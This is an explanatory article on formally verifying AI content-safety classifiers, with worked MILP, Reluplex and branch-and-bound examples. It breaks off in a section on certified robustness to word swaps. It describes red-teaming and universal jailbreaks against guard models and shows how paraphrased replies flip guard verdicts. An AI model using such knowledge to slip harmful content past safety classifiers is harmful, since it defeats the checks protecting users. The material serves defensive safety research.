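# Formal verification of content-safety classifiers and why its certificates miss paraphrases

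## What a robustness certificate says about a safety classifier

A content-safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Chatbot companies run these classifiers alongside the language model to catch, for example, requests for weapons instructions or replies that encourage violence. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by software, to establish that a system has a stated property in every case within a stated scope. When researchers apply it to a safety classifier, they hope to get a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier gives the same decision on every point in a bounded set of inputs, called the input region.

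Much can depend on that decision. The AI company Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

### Where the classifier sits

A safety classifier can screen the requests sent to a language model or the replies it produces. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built *Llama Guard* to do both. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 to output "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories of harm involved. They used 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, holding back a quarter for evaluation. Requests and replies need separate verdicts because an innocent question can get a harmful answer.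 In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

Safety classifiers that developers build from a language model are called guard models. For the current Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to omit the reply when the model classifies a request, and to include the request as context when it classifies a reply. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, but guard models vary widely in size. Those in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, include Qwen3Guard at 0.6 billion parameters and Octopus at 14 billion. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, also covers Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters.

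Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on data generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what is and is not allowed. The first generation, from 2025, had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its first stage is a linear probe, a single weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges (about 5.5% in a one-month trial) to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For a main model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole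 system adds about 1% more computation, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

The operator decides what happens after a classifier flags a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology request to Claude Fable 5 triggers the classifier, a less capable model handles it. Checks can also run after the response. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds and give it a priority score for human review.

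### From text to score

Software first cuts the question about the tiger into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The encoder, by far the largest part of the classifier, turns each token into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer, using information from the others. One vector from the last layer then represents the whole text, usually the final token's in models like GPT and Llama and the first token's in models like BERT. This vector is the embedding, *x*, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B.

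A small final part, the head, turns the embedding into a score. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, study heads of the simplest common form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The head multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. The classifier flags the text if the score *f(x)* exceeds the threshold τ.

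Deployed systems differ from this outline in ways that matter for a proof. Llama Guard has no separate scoring layer, and its score is the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its verdict. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues uses the formula above, but applies it at every token of a reply and takes a running average over successive tokens. For an exchange that reaches the second stage, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier 0.45. A proof about the probe at a single token would therefore cover only part of the decision.

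People also choose the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless.

### The question for the verifier

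Let *R* be an input region. In embedding space it is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. If *R* stands for harmful requests, the property to prove is

$$\forall x \in R:\quad f(x) > \tau$$

The inequality means that every point in the region scores above the threshold, so the classifier flags all of them. For a region of harmless requests, the inequality is reversed, and a proof rules out false alarms in that region.

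A box contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one at a time. It is enough to know the output range, meaning the lowest and highest scores that *f* takes on *R*. If τ is 0.5 and the output range runs from 0.58 to 0.93, every score clears the threshold, which certifies that the classifier flags every point in *R*. A range from 0.12 to 0.37 certifies that it flags none of them. If the range runs from 0.46 to 0.93, the classifier flags some points and lets others through, so no certificate for *R* exists.

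For small networks, mixed-integer programming solvers and satisfiability solvers can find these extremes exactly. A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample, a point of *R* with *f(x)* ≤ τ. It returns SAT ("satisfiable") if such a point exists and UNSAT if none exists, which proves the property. The labels are easy to misread because UNSAT is the favorable result.

Many verifiers compute outer bounds instead of the exact range, because bounds take much less computation. These are a lower limit that no score can fall below and an upper limit that no score can exceed, and they can be wider than the true range. If the true range is 0.58 to 0.93 and the bounds are 0.41 and 0.97, the property holds, but the verifier cannot prove it from the bounds and has to return "unknown".

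The survey *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines two standard terms for describing verifiers. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and its "false" always means a real violation. A certificate is worthless unless the verifier is sound, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness takes computing time, often a great deal of it, and a complete verifier that is still running after a week has given its user no more information than an incomplete one that returned "unknown" after a second.

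### How a proof differs from a test

Developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts on their final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, the paper's term for a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most of the harmful questions in a domain.

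Each red-teaming test reveals the score of one text, so the lowest score seen so far is an upper limit on the true minimum. A single harmful text below the threshold refutes the safety claim, but proving the claim requires a lower limit, which no number of texts above the threshold can supply. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried". The search space is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> different sequences of twenty tokens.

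An earlier version of Anthropic's system shows that the worry is practical. In 569,000 queries, participants in a bounty programme found no single jailbreak that produced nearly fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, though Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic claims only what tests can support. After a bypass of Fable 5 came to light in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The company considers full robustness to jailbreaks probably impossible for any model.

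Red-teaming has one advantage over proof, which is that a successful attack is an actual text that made the whole system produce a harmful answer. A verifier works on a mathematical description of all or part of the classifier, and on a region that someone chose.

### Consistency, correctness and coverage

A certificate proves that the classifier's decision is the same throughout *R* (consistency). It does not prove that the decision is right (correctness) or that *R* contains the texts one cares about (coverage). A guarantee that the classifier will catch a given kind of request however the user words it requires all three, so correctness and coverage need separate evidence.

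Standard definitions differ on whether a classifier's label must be correct or only unchanged. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness as requiring every point within a given distance of an input to receive the correct label for that input. Their "maximal safe radius" is the largest distance within which the network's decision stays the same, whether right or wrong. A harmful request might score 0.03 in a neighbourhood where nothing scores above 0.10. Its safe radius may be large, but the classifier is not locally robust there at any distance, because it already mislabels the request itself.

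A classifier that flags everything can be certified everywhere and still be useless. The sigmoid function σ is always greater than 0, so if τ is 0, *f(x)* > τ holds for every *x* and every region receives a certificate. The classifier catches every harmful request, but it also flags every harmless one. Anthropic came close to this in one domain when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This was a deliberate, temporary measure, and an update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Certificates for harmful biology requests would presumably have been easier to obtain before the update, although the later classifier is better.

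The same thing can happen in the permissive direction. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. When they used the average of the paraphrases' scores as the target, the models drifted towards labelling everything safe. Their verdicts changed less often, but their accuracy on a standard benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos describe this as robustness "in a trivial sense".

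Whether a classifier's label is correct depends on a standard outside the network, and for harmful content that standard is a policy. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on this principle. In some training examples, they deleted the category that a text violated from the instructions and changed the text's label to "safe". The same text can thus have opposite labels under two policies, so a person has to decide which label is right for *R*. That label must also be right throughout *R*. If a box around some harmful requests also contains harmless ones, a proof that the classifier flags everything in the box also proves that it raises false alarms.

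The remaining issue is which paraphrases a certificate covers. Pinneri and Louizos give an example of two refusals with the same meaning. Their scale is the reverse of the one above, with 1 for safe and a cut-off of 0.5. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. If a region around the embedding of the first sentence leaves out the second, a certificate may exist, but it doesn't apply to the second sentence. If the region includes both, the scores within it fall on both sides of the cut-off, so the region can't be certified. All six guard models they tested changed some of their verdicts under paraphrase, so this dilemma will come up often.

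Pinneri and Louizos write their own requirement over a list. For a reply *a*<sub>0</sub> and a set *A* of its paraphrases, with *G* for the guard model, they ask that

$$\forall a_i \in A:\quad \mathrm{label}(G(a_i)) = \mathrm{label}(G(a_0))$$

Running the classifier on each member of *A* is enough to solve this verification problem, because *A* is finite and its members are already listed. A proof is worth the effort only for rewordings that nobody has listed. Whether their embeddings lie inside *R* depends on the language and the encoder, and the solver's output does not show a mismatch between the box *R* and the sentences it should represent (the embedding gap).

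Where a certificate's region lies in the safety classifier's pipeline affects both whether anyone can compute the proof and what the proof covers. If the region lies close to the text, for instance as a set of permitted word changes, its meaning is fairly clear, but *f* must include the encoder. Kezins and colleagues note that exact solvers do not scale to the depth of modern language models and that bounds requiring less computation become too loose to be informative. If the region lies just before the head, the computation can be trivial even for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the region is then a box of vectors, and someone still has to show which sentences map into it.

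## Computing the exact output range of a small classifier with MILP and SMT

A safety classifier with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand, and it calls for the same steps that a solver takes on a larger network. Suppose that an encoder turns each text into just two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and that the head computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad z = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$$

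ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer comes from a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, but the output here is simpler. The classifier flags a text when the score *z* is positive. Adding a sigmoid and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the same texts, since σ(*z*) exceeds 0.5 exactly when *z* exceeds 0.

For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units take the values 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.7 and the classifier flags the text. The input region is a box of radius *r* around this point, in which each coordinate may change by at most *r*. At radius 0.3, *x*<sub>1</sub> runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> from 0.2 to 0.8. Certifying this box requires proving that *z* stays above 0 throughout.

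### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and ReLU leaves these values unchanged. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so *h*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 1.1 after ReLU. The lower bound on the score is then 0.9 − 1.1 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 2.1 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.8. The range [−0.5, 1.8] contains 0, so it doesn't prove whether the score is always positive or always negative.

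No input in the box scores −0.5, because *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 requires *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1.1 requires *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1.3. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds each unit separately.

A linear relaxation keeps the connection. It treats *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> as variables that both hidden units share, and it approximates only the ReLUs whose state is undecided. The first ReLU is always on in this box. The second may be on or off. Write *a* for its input and *h* for its output, with *l* = −0.1 and *u* = 1.1 as the limits on *a*. The graph of *h* against *a* is a bent line, and the smallest convex shape around it is a triangle:

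$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l} = \frac{1.1\,(a + 0.1)}{1.2}$$

Minimising *z* under these constraints is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which solvers can handle efficiently even when it is large. The minimum is at (0.7, 0.2), where *a* = 0.5. The triangle allows *h* to reach 0.55 there, although the real ReLU gives 0.5, so the lower bound on the score is 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.05, which is enough for a certificate. The relaxation's upper bound of 1.3 is exact, because the highest score requires the lowest *h* and the triangle's lower edges coincide with the ReLU.

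### One yes-or-no variable for each undecided ReLU

To find the exact minimum, the solver has to treat the ReLU as a choice between two straight lines. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. One such variable, *d*, is enough here:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge a, \quad h \le a + 0.1\,(1 - d), \quad h \le 1.1\,d, \quad d \in \{0, 1\}$$

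If *d* = 1, the third constraint becomes *h* ≤ *a*, and together with *h* ≥ *a* it forces *h* = *a*, so the unit is on. If *d* = 0, the fourth becomes *h* ≤ 0, which forces *h* = 0, and then *h* ≥ *a* allows only inputs with *a* ≤ 0. The solver compares two ordinary linear programs:

- With *d* = 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least *x*<sub>2</sub> and the score simplifies to 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.3. It runs from 0.1, at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, to 1.3, at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8.
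- With *d* = 0, *x*<sub>1</sub> is at most *x*<sub>2</sub> and the score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.3. It runs from 1.1, at (0.7, 0.7), to 1.3, at (0.8, 0.8).

The exact output range is therefore [0.1, 1.3], and the classifier flags every point in the box.

At radius 0.4 the answer changes, because the box now contains the point (1, 0.1), whose score of 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.1 makes it a counterexample. The lowest score in a box of radius *r* is 0.7 − 2*r*, so a certificate exists for every radius below 0.35. At 0.35 the lowest score is exactly 0, which the classifier lets through. The other two methods stop certifying at smaller radii, interval bounds at 0.175 and the triangle relaxation at about 0.317.

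| Radius | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from the triangle | Exact lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | −0.62 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Up to radius 0.25, both ReLUs stay on throughout the box, so the linear program is exact. At 0.33, only the exact method finds a certificate. At 0.40, all three lower bounds are negative, but only the exact method's negative bound means that a real counterexample exists.

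Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, prove that the four constraints of the exact encoding describe precisely the triangle relaxation if *d* may take any value between 0 and 1. A MILP solver can therefore start from the triangle's bound and improve on it by fixing *d*.

This encoding works well only if the constants are tight. Optimisation textbooks call it a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that switches constraints on and off. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) use one very large M in place of infinity, though they also mention quick ways to estimate a smaller one. Replacing both 0.1 and 1.1 in the example with 10 would leave the exact answer at 0.1 but weaken the relaxation's initial lower bound from 0.05 to −4.65. With hundreds of ReLUs, such a loose bound lets the solver rule out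 few combinations early. To address this, according to Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the verifier MIPVerify starts with coarse interval bounds for each unit and solves linear programs for tighter ones only where they would help.

### Reluplex: break the constraint, then repair it

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver addresses the same problem by deciding whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. The formula may contain, for example, arithmetic on real numbers. For the classifier, the formula describes a violation, in which the input lies in the box, the network's equations hold, and *z* ≤ 0.

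A general SMT solver can express each ReLU as "either *a* ≥ 0 and *h* = *a*, or *a* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0". In the worst case it must try every combination, which for 300 ReLUs means about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these choices by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps all the equations true while some variables are outside their limits, and it moves those variables back one at a time. Reluplex also stores the input *a* and the output *h* of each ReLU as separate variables, which may temporarily violate *h* = max(0, *a*).

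For example, in the box of radius 0.4, the first ReLU is always on, so the score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *h* − 0.3. Suppose the search has reached the original input (1, 0.5), with *a* = *h* = 0.5 and *z* = 0.7. The query requires *z* ≤ 0. One possible run continues as follows.

1. Simplex brings *z* down to 0 by raising *h* from 0.5 to 1.2. All the linear constraints now hold, but the ReLU does not, because *a* is still 0.5.
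2. The solver repairs the ReLU. It could lower *h* again, which would undo the previous step, so it raises *a* to 1.2 and leaves *h* and *z* alone. The equations then move the input to (1.35, 0.15).
3. Both coordinates are inside the box, and *h* equals ReLU(*a*). Every constraint holds, and the solver returns SAT with (1.35, 0.15) as the counterexample.

The solver found a counterexample without needing to check the case in which the ReLU is off. This counterexample scores exactly 0, although the worst point in the box scores −0.1, because a satisfiability solver stops at the first violation it finds. An optimiser would continue until it found the lowest score.

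No repair can succeed in the box of radius 0.3, because each one pushes another variable out of its limits. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU, and when the count reaches five it splits the problem into two cases, *a* ≥ 0 and *a* ≤ 0. Simplex finds both infeasible, since the score is at least 0.1 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so Reluplex returns UNSAT.

Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex derives tighter bounds on the variables during the search, and a tighter bound can settle whether a ReLU is on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the solver identifies which earlier split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

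The Reluplex paper tested its method on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At the time, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The ACAS Xu prototype had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

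Katz and colleagues first gave several solvers eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Among the general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSAT answered two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, each in a second, and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries were satisfiable, however, so this comparison measured how fast the solvers find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists.

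Proofs took much longer. One property limits the "clear of conflict" score (lower is better) when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million splits. Reluplex also found an input on which one network's output contradicted the lookup table. In tests of local robustness, running time rose steeply with the size of the box. For one input, a proof took six seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. The researchers acknowledged that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic does not strictly guarantee soundness.

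The inputs of the aircraft networks are physical quantities, so an engineer can interpret a box such as "the intruder is at least this far away", unlike a box of embedding coordinates.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a from-scratch re-implementation of the Reluplex procedure, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). The first version used its own linear programming engine instead of the modified open-source one in Reluplex, and it could reason to a limited extent about the network as a whole. Researchers have since used Marabou on many kinds of network, including sentence classifiers.

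### Sherlock: from yes-or-no answers to a range

Reluplex checks one threshold at a time, so Dutta and colleagues had to query it repeatedly with ever smaller intervals to get an output range. Their tool, Sherlock, computes the range directly by alternating between a fast search and a slow one.

The local search works because a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay on. From its current point, Sherlock identifies which units are on, computes the slope of the score, and solves a linear program to find the best point with the same on-off pattern. It repeats this until the score stops improving. The global search then uses MILP to check the whole box for a point that beats the current best by at least a tolerance δ. If it finds one, the local search resumes from there; otherwise, the range is known to within δ.

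To find the minimum score at radius 0.3, Sherlock could start at (1, 0.5), where both units are on and the score is 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.3. Solving one linear program lowers *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0.2 and the score to 0.1. With the tolerance δ = 0.001 that Dutta and colleagues used, the MILP solver then searches for a point scoring 0.099 or less and finds none. Sherlock therefore reports 0.099, a valid lower limit just below the true minimum. The procedure always ends because the score has a finite minimum and every round that continues lowers the score by at least δ.

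One of their experiments uses output ranges to certify a decision among several labels. They trained a network with 350 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then let the pixels in a 5 × 10 block vary in an image of a 5. Sherlock computed a range of 9.62 to 13.4 for the "5" score and an upper bound of 5.71 for every other digit's score. The ranges do not overlap, so no change to that block can alter the label.

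Sherlock computed the output range of a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 hidden units in just under ten minutes. Reluplex failed to finish within an hour on four of the six networks in that test, although having to run repeated queries put it at a disadvantage. Connection density also affected the outcome. Among random networks with ten inputs and 250 hidden units, Sherlock solved 99 of 100 when 5% of the possible connections were present, but none of 100 when about half were.

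Another way to save work is to shrink the network before solving it. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge groups of hidden units and give each merged connection a range of weights instead of a single weight. If the merged unit keeps the old weights, the computed range can miss the true output. In one small example, an input of 1 produces an output of 2 in the original network but 1 in the merged one. They avoid this by multiplying the outgoing weights by the number of units merged, and they prove that the resulting range always contains the real one. On the ACAS Xu networks, merging more units made the computation faster and the range wider.

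### Branch and bound

MILP solvers, Reluplex and most current verifiers are all forms of branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem that is quick to compute, and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem into parts and bounds each one, dropping a part as soon as its bound is good enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reports an argument by Bunel and colleagues that the SMT and MILP methods are both special cases of this scheme.

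The box of radius 0.33 needs one split because the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.04, which doesn't prove that the score stays positive. The lowest score is 0.04 with the undecided ReLU fixed as on and 1.04 with it fixed as off. Both are positive, so the certificate is complete.

A verifier can also split the input region. In the box of radius 0.3, interval bounds fail because *x*<sub>1</sub> varies too much. If the verifier cuts the box into seven equal strips along *x*<sub>1</sub>, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of about 0.014 in each strip, which proves the property without linear programming. This works well with two coordinates, or with the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. An embedding may have 4,096 coordinates, and halving the box once along each would produce about 10<sup>1233</sup> smaller boxes. Verifiers for such inputs have to split very few coordinates,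 or split on ReLUs instead.

Branch and bound gets further when it can drop branches early. Liao and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that had won the field's annual competition four times in a row, on six image classifiers that had not been trained to be easy to verify. On one with only 500 ReLUs, it certified 35% of the images with a limit of 30 seconds per image and 40% with 2,000 seconds. For half the images, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Extra time helps so little because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that matter.

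Their alternative, partial MILP, works through the network layer by layer and computes limits for each unit by solving a separate small MILP. Each MILP uses the exact encoding, with a variable *d* that must be 0 or 1, only for the few ReLUs where it helps most, and keeps the triangle for the others. For the final scores of the smaller networks, it encodes 14 to 17 ReLUs exactly. The running time is then exponential in the number of ReLUs encoded exactly and roughly proportional to the size of the network.

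How much the bound improves depends on which ReLUs are encoded exactly. To choose them, Liao and colleagues solve the relaxed linear program once and measure how far each ReLU's output in that solution is from its correct value. In the two-input network at radius 0.3, the relaxed solution has *h* = 0.55 where the correct value is 0.5. Since *h* enters the score with a weight of −1, encoding this ReLU exactly can raise the lower bound by at most 0.05, and it does raise it by that much, from 0.05 to 0.1. Liao and colleagues prove that their estimate is never smaller than the actual improvement, so a ReLU with an estimate of 0 can safely keep its triangle. Their method needed about a sixth as many exact ReLUs as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy.

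The method first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds to decide the easy images, then uses partial MILP on the rest. Across the six networks, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58% to 8–15%, with an average time per image of 46 to 417 seconds. This is an advance for exact encodings, but the largest of the six networks has about 2 million parameters. Llama Guard 4 is about 6,000 times as large, and the encoding cannot express most of its layers.

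### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also showed why no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. They translated a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all the clauses together. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with conditions *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>, the network computes

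$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This is 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 if at least one is true. A negated condition is 1 − *x*, which is linear. With *n* clauses, the sum of the *y* values can reach *n* only if the whole formula is satisfiable. An algorithm that could always compute the exact maximum of such a network quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

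The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the proof also has to rule out values such as 0.5. The original construction allows 0.5 because it requires ReLU(ε − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε, and this sum is 0 when *x* is 0.5. Requiring ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) to equal ½ instead rules out such values, because for *x* between 0 and 1 this is true only if *x* is 0 or 1.

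*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixed flaws in both halves of the original NP-completeness proof, confirmed the result, and extended it to networks with just one layer. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that the result holds even for networks with one output, and that practical networks easily meet the remaining conditions on the weights. A safety classifier with a single score and a shallow head is therefore not generally exempt from this result.

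The result means that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle every combination of network and region in polynomial time. It also suggests that certificates can be harder to check than counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while the evidence for a certificate may be a search tree with millions of branches.

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, however, so a particular classifier may still be easy to verify. Verification time depends mainly on how many ReLUs are undecided in the region, and a smaller region usually leaves fewer undecided. If the head has no ReLUs, as with a single weighted sum, one pass over the coordinates finds the exact minimum. NP-hardness also applies only to computing exact answers, and interval bounds are fast to compute on every ReLU network.

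The size of a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Liao and colleagues tested a seventh image classifier, with 107,496 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN decided every image, taking two seconds on average. The classifier's developers had trained it to be easy to verify, but this reduced its accuracy, and it labelled only 29% of the images correctly.

### Why a transformer does not fit the encoding

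All the exact methods above require the network to be piecewise linear. Once a MILP solver has fixed every binary variable, only linear constraints remain, and these describe a region with flat sides. A finite number of flat pieces can reproduce a ReLU exactly, but not a curve. The encoders of modern safety classifiers are transformers, which contain curved operations in every layer.

Attention, the operation by which a transformer lets each token draw on the others, is the main source of them. It computes, for each attention head,

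$$B = \frac{Q^{T} K}{\sqrt{d_K}}, \qquad Z = V \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(B)$$

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* all depend on the input, and *d<sub>K</sub>* is the number of coordinates in each column of *Q* and *K*. In a ReLU network, the solver multiplies variables only by fixed weights, but here it would have to multiply variables by each other, first in *B* and again in *Z*. Softmax turns the entries of *B* into positive weights that add up to 1 by applying an exponential to each entry and dividing by a sum of exponentials.

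Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation, which changes with the input. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

A softmax or sigmoid at the end of a classifier can be removed before verification because it preserves the order of the scores. Dutta and colleagues removed the final softmax from their digit classifier for this reason. The softmax inside the attention operation has to stay, since later layers use its actual output values.

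Verifiers can still enclose a curve between straight lines or flat planes, as the triangle encloses a ReLU. A proof from such an enclosure is sound, but the method is no longer complete. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, work on the planes for a product *xy*. If both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, the standard planes are

$$\max(0,\; x + y - 1) \;\le\; xy \;\le\; \min(x, y)$$

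At the midpoint the product is 0.25, and the planes allow anything from 0 to 0.5. One entry of *B* may sum 64 such products. If all of them are at the midpoint, the true entry is 16 / √64 = 2, while the enclosure allows values from 0 to 4. Softmax and the layers above then widen this range further.

Huang and colleagues tune the planes to each property, which lets them verify 85% of the cases where earlier methods fail. They write that exact SMT and MILP methods do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, a 2018 language model whose smaller version has 110 million parameters. So in a safety classifier with a transformer encoder, exact solving is an option only for a small piecewise-linear head.

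## Certificates for edited text: swapped words and added tokens

An input region can also be a set of texts, and then the proof has to cover the encoder. A researcher lists edits that should leave the correct label unchanged, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same decision on every text those edits can produce. Most of this research dates from 2019 to 2021, and most of it concerns classifiers that label reviews positive or negative.

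### Boxes around word vectors

Suppose each word in a ten-word request can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms. Each position then has six options, which gives 6<sup>10</sup> = 60,466,176 possible sentences. A small classifier could just about run on all of them, but longer texts have too many variants for this. Among the IMDB film reviews that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, the median review had 10<sup>31</sup> permitted variants, and one had 10<sup>271</sup>.

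They replaced the list of sentences with a box. A text classifier begins by looking up a vector φ(*w*) for each word *w*. If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of words allowed at position *i*, the limits on coordinate *j* of that position are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

With 300 coordinates per word, verifying the ten-word request requires tracking 3,000 pairs of limits instead of checking 60 million sentences. Interval bound propagation carries these limits through the network. Every permitted sentence lies inside the box, so a proof for the box covers them all. The box also contains points that match no sentence. For example, if two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box includes (0, 0) and (1, 1). A proof can fail because of such a point even when the classifier handles every real sentence correctly.

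Each word could be replaced by any of up to eight near neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. A language model then filtered out replacements that made the text much less probable. Giving all synonyms the same vector would stop swaps between them from affecting the classifier, but it would also give the same vector to words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

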